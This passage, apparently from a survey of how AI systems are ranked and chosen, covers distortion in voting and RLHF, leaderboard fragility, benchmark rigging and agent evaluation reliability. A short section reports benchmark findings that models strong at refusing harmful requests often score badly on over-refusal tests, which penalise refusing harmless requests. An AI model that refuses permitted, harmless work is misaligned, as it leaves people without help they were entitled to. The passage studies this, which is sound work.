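Wang and Shah also prove that the rule for choosing must involve chance. For any rule that doesn't, there are reviewers for whom it does no better than guessing. Taking the average, median or majority has the same flaw, however many reviewers there are. For example, one reviewer with an enormous bias can decide the average.

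The advantage over guessing can be very small, and protecting against the worst reviewers sacrifices a lot of accuracy when the reviewers are good. Wang and Shah simulated items with values between 0 and 1, and one reviewer who adds a full point to everything. The best version of *w* that they tried is right about 54.5% of the time. If both reviewers report the true values, the same version is right about 61% of the time, while simply picking the higher score would always be right. The result refutes the common belief that uncalibrated scores contain nothing beyond their order, but anyone with reason to trust the judges should use the scores directly. The proof also assumes that each reviewer's scores agree with that reviewer's own order, which Wang and Shah note is often untrue in quick online tasks, where people spend only seconds on an answer.

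### When one choice has to serve many people

Choosing on ranks loses more when a group has to share one choice. Suppose ten clerks at the housing office vote on whether to use Ash or Birch, and the vote is five to five. Suppose also that each clerk has one point of benefit to divide between the two systems. The five who prefer Ash may hardly care, and divide their points almost equally. The five who prefer Birch may get nothing from Ash. Ash then provides about 2.5 points of benefit in total, and Birch about 7.5. The vote would be the same if the strong feelings were on the other side, so whichever system the office picks, it may get only about a third of the benefit the other would have provided.

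This ratio is what researchers call *distortion*. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, define it for a voting rule as the largest possible value of

(total benefit of the best option) / (total benefit of the option that the rule picks)

over all the benefits that could lie behind the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option. For the tied vote between Ash and Birch, any rule that names one of them has a distortion of 3. Tossing a coin does better. Its average benefit is 5 whatever the clerks feel, so the worst ratio is 7.5/5, or 1.5.

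With more options the loss can be far greater. Suppose everyone ranks all *m* options, and each person has one point of benefit divided among them. The simplest rule, plurality, picks the option that most people put first. At least one person in *m* put the winner first, and each of them gives it at least 1/*m* of a point. With *n* people, the winner's total benefit is at least *n*/*m*². No option can have a total above *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*², which is 100 for ten options. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless it uses chance. The loss can be this large because rankings don't show whether someone's first choice is worth the whole point to them or barely more than their last.

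Picking partly at random reduces the worst case from around m² to around √m. One such rule uses a coin toss. On heads it picks any option at random, and on tails it favours options people ranked highly. Its guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the √m limit. But few offices would accept a procurement rule that ignores everybody's views half the time.

These results assume that each person's benefits, added up over all the options, come to the same total. Without that or some other restriction, one person's benefit could outweigh everyone else's put together, and no rule based on rankings could guarantee anything. A different restriction allows a much better guarantee. If people and options are points in a space, and everyone prefers whatever is nearer, a rule discovered in 2020 always picks an option whose total distance from the people is at most three times the minimum. No rule that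 uses only rankings and involves no randomness can guarantee a lower multiple.

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) shows that even a few comparisons are enough for a reasonable guarantee in this setting. A knockout tournament among *m* candidates, with each match decided by majority, takes *m* − 1 matches, and its distortion grows with the logarithm of *m*. With fewer than *m* − 1 matches, the distortion can be unlimited.

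Distance is a poor way to describe preferences between AI systems, though it is a natural way to describe political opinions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it implies that if one person likes both X and Y, anyone else who likes X must also like Y. But a lawyer and a programmer might both be happy with one assistant, while only the lawyer has any use for another that is excellent at contracts and poor at code.

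All these figures describe the worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in real votes. Anagnostides and colleagues took results from the Eurovision Song Contest and Formula One and applied a rule that minimises the worst-case loss, which usually picked the actual winner.

### What a few numbers add

If the loss comes from not knowing how strongly people feel, the remedy is to ask them. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, work out how many questions this takes. Everyone gives a full ranking and may then be asked how much they value a few of the options.

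The simplest version asks each person to value their top *q* options and picks the option with the highest total. With *m* options, its distortion is at most 1 + (*m* − 1)/*q*. For ten options, that limit is 10 with one question per person and 4 with three. One question per clerk would have broken the tied vote at the housing office. The clerks who prefer Ash would have valued it at about 0.5 each, and those who prefer Birch would have valued it at 1 each, so Birch would have won by 5 to 2.5.

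A cleverer version uses each person's ranking to decide what to ask. It finds the last option worth at least, say, half as much as the person's favourite by starting in the middle of the ranking and halving the remaining list with each question. It then treats everything above that point as equally good. A few such searches with different fractions show roughly how quickly the person's enthusiasm declines down the ranking.

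| What the rule learns from each person | Worst-case loss with *m* options |
|---|---|
| A ranking only, no use of chance | about m² |
| A ranking only, choice partly random | about √m |
| A ranking and the value of the first choice | m |
| A ranking and about log m values | about √m |
| A ranking and about (log m)² values | a constant, whatever *m* is |

The first two rows assume that everyone's benefits add up to the same total. The last three don't, but they need people's answers to be on a common scale. Those answers can be rough, because the guarantees get worse only by a constant if each answer is within a fixed factor of the truth. Amanatidis and colleagues show that much easier questions, such as "is this one at least twice as good as that one?", can replace the numerical ones in the last row if everyone's benefits again add up to the same total.

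### Training a model on votes

The usual way to train a language model on human comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes to infer a reward for every answer, then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The developer also limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, the *reference policy*, so that it doesn't start producing nonsense. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves the same goal without a separate reward model.

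This procedure treats all users as one person with somewhat erratic taste. Gölz and colleagues ask how much benefit users lose as a result when their tastes differ. In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every answer and votes by a personal Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap in strength between two answers is β times the difference in benefit. β, called the temperature, controls how closely votes follow benefits. A user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5.

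Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user votes once, some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited users. Their proof uses a population in which the best answer can't be identified from the votes. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. In a vote between A and another answer, the minority nearly always choose A, while the majority choose the other answer 62% of the time. Overall, votes split 50–50 between every pair of answers, even though A's average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other answer.

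The votes are misleading because a vote can only count once. The minority care ten times as much as the majority, but their preference moves their chance of voting for A only about four times as far from 50%. With many answers to choose from, no method can find A except by luck. The general formula for the loss that no method can avoid is:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Loss no method can avoid | Most that RLHF can lose if free to move |
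|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as votes become more reliable (higher β). This is because voters' inconsistency shows how strongly they feel, as with the rating gaps on leaderboards, and at high β they are almost never inconsistent about anything that matters to them. Noise also helps by keeping the loss from growing with the number of options, as it would under exact rankings.

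*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, instead of giving answers a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that its loss never exceeds the amount that no method can avoid, whatever the users want and however far the model is allowed to move.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. With no limit on how far the model can move from the reference policy, their worst case is somewhere between about β and the square of the unavoidable loss. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. The example behind this result has three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Nearly all the votes compare *a* or *b* with *c*, so the rewards of *a* and *b* depend almost entirely on how each does against *c*. But the reference policy almost never produces *c*, and the limit prevents the model from learning to. The model can only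 choose between *a* and *b*, which users have hardly ever compared, and the fitted rewards put them in the wrong order.

Leaderboards that fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes can also fail to put the most beneficial model first. Gölz and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, another model on the list could provide about β times the average benefit of the top one. They don't estimate how often gaps like this occur on real leaderboards.

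### The reply in defence of RLHF

The exponential loss suggested that the most common training method could fail badly just because people disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the loss to a different cause. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the second shows what happens when people compare the kind of answers that the model itself produces, which the first left open.

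How often an answer appears in the comparisons can differ from how often the reference policy produces it. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the two frequencies are very different, since *c* dominates the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the model's output. Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by a number *B*, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. They also assume *reward clipping*, which cuts off rewards beyond a set limit. In what they call a representative range of limits on how far the model can move, the worst-case loss is then proportional to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors.

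*B* is a logarithm, so it grows slowly. It is about 3 if no answer is more than 20 times as common in one distribution as in the other, and about 7 if the difference is a thousandfold. When the two distributions match, the loss is proportional to β, as it is for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger. A summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers calls the loss from a mismatch relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

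The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning holds even when the comparisons and the reference policy differ without limit and the rewards are unclipped. Oko and colleagues restrict both the difference and the rewards. Which result applies to a developer depends largely on where the votes came from. Votes on the current model's own answers are close to the matched case. Votes that somebody else collected on other models' answers may be far from it, and when they are, Nash learning has the stronger guarantee. In both papers, part of the loss is unavoidable because it comes from the votes rather than the training method.

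### More votes from each person, or more than one answer

That part of the loss depends on having one vote per user. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each user must compare the same two models on the same task before the order by average benefit can be recovered. If Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between any two models, it is necessary and sufficient for the number of repeats to grow with log(1/Δ). This growth is very slow, so the number of repeats only roughly doubles when Δ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

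The obvious method needs far more repeats. It estimates each user's benefit gap from their votes, limits the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages over users. For a user whose true gap is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so the average is biased. With this method, removing the bias takes a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², which grows a hundredfold when Δ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

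One of Aiyer and Shao's remedies is a small change to the formula. If a model wins *W* of a user's *d* votes, the usual estimate of the gap is ln(W/(d − W))/β, which is infinite when the model wins every time. They replace it with

(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β

where H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H₀ is 0. Five wins out of five now give 2.28/β instead of infinity, and the bias shrinks exponentially as *d* grows.

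Real leaderboards are far from collecting such data. Aiyer and Shao note that in January 2024 Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and rarely on the same request. Their result also requires a user's repeated votes to be independent. Someone who remembers choosing the left-hand answer will probably choose it again, and the second vote then adds no information. Gölz and colleagues allow for such users, and prove that the same loss remains for a wide class of methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, even with several votes from each person.

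A developer can also give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the fact that chatbots with user accounts have some information about each user. If half the users want one answer, half want another, and neither half benefits from the other's choice, then a model that can tell the two groups apart provides the full possible benefit, twice what any single mix of answers provides.

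Their training method still needs only one vote per user. For every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, it guarantees the same worst-case factor that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's loss almost disappears. But if group membership is unrelated to what people want, the old limit still applies in full.

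Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one vote per person from the ratings, trained on those votes, and used other people's ratings to measure the benefit. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have provided 28% more benefit than Nash learning did, but only 8% more than the new method. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's answers, but researchers can rarely measure the loss directly, and here they could because they had the ratings as well as the votes.

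## Do rankings hold when the votes, tasks or rivals change?

Choosing by rank can serve a buyer badly even when the ranking is correct. The buyer also needs the ranking to hold when conditions change, because an office's letters differ from the test questions, and the voters and rival systems will be different next month. Rankings often hold up better than scores do, but how well depends on which of these changes.

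### Why orders often carry over when scores don't

Some of the best evidence for rankings comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its main test uses 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers cut the reported error rate on that test from 28.2% to 3.57%, and the field treated this as progress in recognising images generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine whether this was justified. One step in the reasoning, which they call *extrapolation*, is inferring results on other image tests from results on ImageNet. They find that models' ranks mostly carry over to the other tests, though their scores often don't.

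In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original method of collecting photographs. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but stayed in the same order. Recht and colleagues blamed subtle differences between the two sets of photographs. They doubted that years of tuning to the original test had caused the drop, because it was smaller for newer models. In the same year Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet models on other image tests and found almost the same order.

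Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) went further with ImageNot, a dataset with different images from ImageNet's. They took six well-known learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot. The scores were much lower, but the algorithms made similar gains over one another. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that this is enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. Engineers mainly need to know which method is better, and for that purpose a wrong error rate does little harm if the order is right.

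Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the argument for ImageNet, with some reservations. Small corruptions of the images sharply reduce performance, and the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per photograph. Buyers have a further reason for caution, because Salaudeen and Hardt compared methods trained on the same data, whereas the language models on sale differ in both training data and methods.

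A ranking can stay the same even when scores fall sharply, because a harder test usually lowers every model's score. A model that leads by ten points stays ahead unless its score falls by at least ten points more than its rival's. Large leads are therefore much more likely to hold than small ones.

In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) measured how well model rankings carry over between library cataloguing tasks. Language models wrote the benchmark's 62,899 documents, each with an assigned subject, genre and style. Models sort the documents into 21 subjects in one task and into 133 genres and forms, such as sermons or maps, in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score was 0.889 for subject and 0.261 for genre. The rank correlation between the two tasks across 24 models was still 0.815.

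SHELF's ranking of models on subjects also agreed with rankings on human-made material. Across 21 models, the correlation was 0.870 with passages from Project Gutenberg's books and 0.765 with real catalogue records. Documents in SHELF often contain the words of their own labels, which makes the task easier, but removing those words lowered the correlations only to 0.831 and 0.748. Bommarito concludes that a library can use SHELF to help compare models, but not to estimate their accuracy on that library's catalogue.

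Models can still change places considerably between rankings with correlations of this size. Among 24 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.815 corresponds to a typical shift of about four places, so a ranking can separate good models from bad ones but can't identify the best. Some models move much further. BERT, an older model, came 21st of 25 at recognising a document's subject but third at recognising its register, or style.

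The correlation also depends on which models are compared. When only nine models had finished, all of them small, the correlation between subject and genre was 0.450, which Bommarito considered too uncertain to support any claim. The later rise to 0.815 may have been partly luck, but a wider range of models would also tend to raise the correlation, because two tests can easily rank very unequal models in the same order. If a buyer has narrowed the choice to five similar systems, two tests will probably rank them less consistently than the correlation over the full list suggests.

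### Tests of the same thing that disagree

Rankings don't always carry over from one test to another, even when the tests have similar names. Bommarito notes that general rankings did not reliably predict how models performed on FinMTEB, a set of finance tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Diddee and colleagues (2026) showed tests which appear to measure the same ability can rank models differently.

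In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capabilities such as reasoning and 39 testing aspects of safety such as bias. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Four benchmarks barely separated the best model from the middle one, and four others gave unreliable rankings because of how models formatted their answers. Excluding these eight left 48 benchmarks.

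Rankings on capability tests mostly agreed. Rankings from a knowledge test and a reasoning test often agreed as closely as rankings from two knowledge tests. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of a single general ability, which they note may drive performance on many of these tests. If it does, a capability ranking holds on other capability tests partly because they all measure much the same thing.

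Rankings on safety tests agreed far less. Correlations between tests of bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of *over-refusal*, which penalise refusing harmless ones. A buyer who picked the model that ranked first at refusing harmful requests could easily end up with one of the worst for over-refusal.

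Sharing a format sometimes predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than testing the same concept did. Desai and colleagues ran a regression of agreement between pairs of benchmarks on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers marked by a language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced format to two categories, marked by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

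Some tests may also measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

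Safety may have many separate parts, and two good tests of different parts can disagree, so Desai and colleagues don't take weak correlations between safety tests as proof that the tests are badly made. But someone who has only one safety ranking still can't rely on it much, since first place on one test may be almost no guide to a system's rank on another.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The requests and voters on a vote-based leaderboard change every day. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to put a different model first.

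Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs alone. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and start with the two closest models on either side of the cut-off, which for first place are the leader and the runner-up. For every vote, including votes on other models, they estimate how much the gap between those two would shrink if that vote counted slightly less. They delete the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a set share of the total, then refit the Bradley–Terry model to check whether the two have changed places. If not, they move on to the next closest pair.

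The second fit is exact, so every change of order that the method reports is real. But the search can miss a set of votes that would have changed the order, so passing the test doesn't prove that a leaderboard is stable. Checking about 50,000 votes takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

Deleting just two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena was enough for GPT-4-1106-preview to overtake GPT-4-0125-preview for first place. The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a small sample can't be the whole explanation.

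Losses to weak models matter most because, in a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote affects a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak rival, losing to it lowers the model's score almost twice as much as losing to an equal. But deleting two such losses from a model with 3,500 fairly close contests would raise its rating by only about half an Elo point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost tied to begin with.

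Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other leaderboards and, for comparison, on two sports.

| Data | Deletions that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
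| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench's ranking is much more stable than those of the other AI leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and experts cast its human votes. But MT-bench also has only six models, while the Chatbot Arena data has 64, so the scores of MT-bench's top two models may have been further apart. Huang and colleagues found that close scores make a ranking more fragile. The comparison therefore can't show how much of MT-bench's stability comes from better questions and voters.

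### What a deletion test does and doesn't prove

The test proves that removing a few specific votes would change the order of a ranking. It doesn't give the probability that new votes would change the order. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared the effects of targeted and random changes to the same votes. Thirty random changes barely affected the order. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes reduced Kendall's tau between the old and new orders to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped order. Their search needed five deletions to change first place, while Huang and colleagues needed two, which indicates how approximate these searches are.

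The share of votes that must be deleted to change the leader can also make a larger leaderboard look more fragile, even when the statistical evidence for its leader is equally strong. Suppose A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 votes. The 95% interval for A's win rate is about 50.0% to 52.0%, which just excludes a tie. Deleting 201 of A's wins, or about 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. If A instead wins 501,000 of a million votes, its lead is just as unlikely to be luck, but deleting about 0.2% of the votes reverses it.

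If two deletions are enough to swap two systems, the systems are nearly tied, however many votes there are. A reader could have learned much the same from the margins of error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, counting a swap only when the new leader's confidence interval lay entirely above the old one's. At the cut-offs they tested, this took 13 times as many deletions on average. Swapping 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena took two deletions by the ordinary standard and 19 by the stricter one. On Webdev Arena, swapping 12th and 13th took three and 342 respectively.

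Intervals don't remove the problem completely. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was the sole leader even after allowing for its interval, but was no longer the sole leader when they deleted a small share of the votes.

The test also doesn't show that the deleted votes were mistakes. A language model that Huang and colleagues used as a judge rated both Chatbot Arena votes as atypical, but a voter can have a good reason to prefer a weaker model's answer. Removing every surprising vote from a leaderboard would also remove the upsets that the Bradley–Terry model needs to measure gaps between models.

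The worst case matters most when somebody is trying to cause it. Min and others, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena. A company with a commercial interest in first place has a reason to look for the most effective votes, so random error is a poor guide to how far it could shift the ranking.

### When a rival enters or leaves

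The order of two systems can also change because of a third. A model's Bradley–Terry score depends on its results against all its rivals, so removing one rival removes evidence about all the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places, though most pairs kept their order (tau was about 0.97). Companies regularly retire old models, so rankings can change in this way without anyone intending it.

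Some leaderboards built from test scores have a similar weakness. They rank models by *mean win rate*, the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. This avoids adding up scores on different scales, but it makes each model's result depend on which other models are listed. In the invented example below, Elm and Fir take five tests, and Hazel is added later.

| | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
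|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84 | 78 | 60 |
| Test 2 | 80 | 74 | 55 |
| Test 3 | 86 | 80 | 62 |
| Test 4 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Test 5 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Mean win rate before Hazel joins | 60% | 40% | |
| Mean win rate after Hazel joins | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Elm leads at first because it beats Fir on three of the five tests. Adding Hazel puts Fir ahead, although Elm's and Fir's scores haven't changed, because Fir beats Hazel on every test while Elm loses to Hazel on tests 4 and 5. A company could exploit this by entering several models slightly weaker than its main one. Huang and colleagues attribute this trick to research by Perlitz and others.

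*Pairwise majority* avoids the problem by comparing two models at a time and preferring the one that does better on more tasks. Elm beats Fir by three tests to two whether or not Hazel is on the list. But majorities can be circular, as with the voters who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Gordienko and colleagues checked two large benchmarks for such circles and found that in each, one model beat every other, so at least the top of the order was clear.

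### How many tasks must change to alter the winner

A developer can also change the results by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues treat each task as a voter and such training as a bribe. For each model on a benchmark, they calculate the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on for the model to rank first. They assume that training gives a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else, which favours a developer who cheats.

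The study used results for 22 models on 57 MMLU subjects and for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

| Way of combining the tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 |

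Mean win rate is the hardest to rig in both cases. A likely reason is that even the best models' average scores are well below 100%, so under a ranking by average score, perfect scores on a few tasks can make up for poor ones elsewhere. Under mean win rate, a leading model on a long list may beat nearly all its rivals on nearly every task, so a cheat has to do the same. Finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But ordinary software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks, so this difficulty offers little protection in practice.

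The median model is usually far from first place, and the danger is greater with models already near it. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would put 14% of the models first by average score, compared with 5% by mean win rate or pairwise majority. These percentages are very uncertain because they are based on only 22 models.

The choice of rule therefore depends on whether cheating or a change in the set of models is the more serious threat. HELM, a large academic benchmark project, first used mean win rate, but in 2025 it chose average scores for a newer leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which models are included. Results from Gordienko and colleagues show that using average scores makes cheating easier.

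### A top ten with something for everyone

A ranking can also fail by leaving out of its top places the models that a large minority wants. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* with six models, *a* to *f*. Suppose 60% of users rank them from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's order, so someone from the minority who tries the top three gets the three models they like least.

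Haghtalab and colleagues then construct a second population with the same vote totals for every pair, but where everybody's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. The top three would suit these users very well. A leaderboard based only on the totals for each pair would be the same for both populations.

They propose requiring *local stability*. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, no more than 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, the list of *a*, *b* and *c* fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all three. For a full ranking to be locally stable, its top two, its top three and every longer list must pass.

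To build such a ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues select models in rounds. In each round, they pick one or more models that suit many of the users not yet satisfied by earlier picks, then set aside the users who are now satisfied. Each user has to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the length of the list. That would be a big change for a site like Chatbot Arena, where each visitor casts very few votes.

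They tested the idea on simulated users because the method has to choose which pairs each user sees, so it can't use votes already collected. They took the top 20 models from LMArena's data and their order in each of the 20 largest categories of request. Each simulated user's preferences were a random variation on one category's order. When users' preferences stayed close to that order, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it passed in every case. Both versions of the new method always passed.

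The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a list of a fixed length *k*, it limits the dissatisfied share of users to about 16/*k*, which is no limit for a list of 16 models or fewer. For a full ranking, the guarantee is about four times weaker. The support for using the method on a top-ten list therefore comes from the simulations. Nobody yet knows how often real leaderboards leave out a large minority's favourite.

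### Why more tasks may not help an agent leaderboard

When a ranking of agents seems unreliable, running more tests often helps very little. An agent is a language model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. A model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another, and a thousand extra tasks with the same scaffold won't show this.

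Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the problem using about 30,000 runs from the agent leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, which by then covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. (They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) They define *reliability* as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models, leaving aside effects that don't alter the order. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, it is

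V_model / (V_model + V_task/t + V_scaffold/s + V_rest/(t × s))

V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_task comes from particular models suiting particular tasks, V_scaffold from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and V_rest from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by *t* but leaves V_scaffold/*s* unchanged.

Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and V_rest is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while four scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

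The real data follows the same pattern. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by less than 0.10 on every benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. The same leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide for someone buying a complete agent but a poor one for someone choosing a model for their own software.

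Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so estimates of the scaffold's effect are very rough. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the models would match on the same tasks. The lowest result, again for Online-Mind2Web, was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

For ranking models on many kinds of work, spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves reliability much more than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 without any extra tasks. Running the full set of tests costs more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

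They also used their statistical model to rank language models by estimated lasting ability, and compared that ranking with four benchmarks they hadn't used. The average Kendall's tau was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Many neighbouring models also couldn't be separated, because each had a nearly even chance of being the better one.

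### When an order deserves trust

A ranking can be trusted if the gaps between systems are larger than the effect of whatever will change. For new voters or new questions of the same kind, the margin of error shows how large that effect is likely to be. For different tasks, the best evidence is that similar models keep their order across several tests of the same kind of work, preferably marked in different ways. If rivals are likely to be added or removed, a direct comparison between two systems is safer than their places on a long list. Buyers of agents also need results for the scaffold they plan to use, or for several scaffolds if they haven't chosen one. If developers stand to gain from first place, the tasks or votes need protection from them.

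## What happens when the top-ranked system is chosen?

A system that comes first on a test usually does so partly through luck, so it tends to do worse in use than its score suggests. This happens even if nobody cheats and the test treats every system alike.

### Part quality, part error

Suppose the housing office wants the system that would handle the largest share of its tenants' letters properly. It can't try a hundred systems on real letters, so it uses their scores on a public test as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The simplest model of this choice is

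U = V + X

where U is a system's score, V its true value to the office and X the error. The error includes luck with the questions and any mismatch between the questions and the office's letters.

Suppose the true values and the errors each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and are unrelated to each other. The true values have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 4, and the errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 6.9. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 16 + 48 = 64 and a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between scores and true values is 4/8, or 0.5.

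A high score can come from a good system or a lucky error, and usually comes from some of each. With bell curves, the average true value of systems that score U is

μ + r(U − μ), where r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Here μ is the average of all the systems, σ_V² is the variance of the true values, and σ_X² is the variance of the errors. In the example, r is 16/64, so on average only a quarter of a system's lead over the rest is real.

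The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. On the public test, that is 20 points above average, or a score of 90. Only 5 of those points reflect a higher true value, so the winner's true value is about 75, or 1.25 standard deviations above average on the scale of true values.

| Candidates | Top score, in standard deviations above average | Winner's true value, in standard deviations above average | Top score | Winner's true value |
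|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 90.1 | 75.0 |
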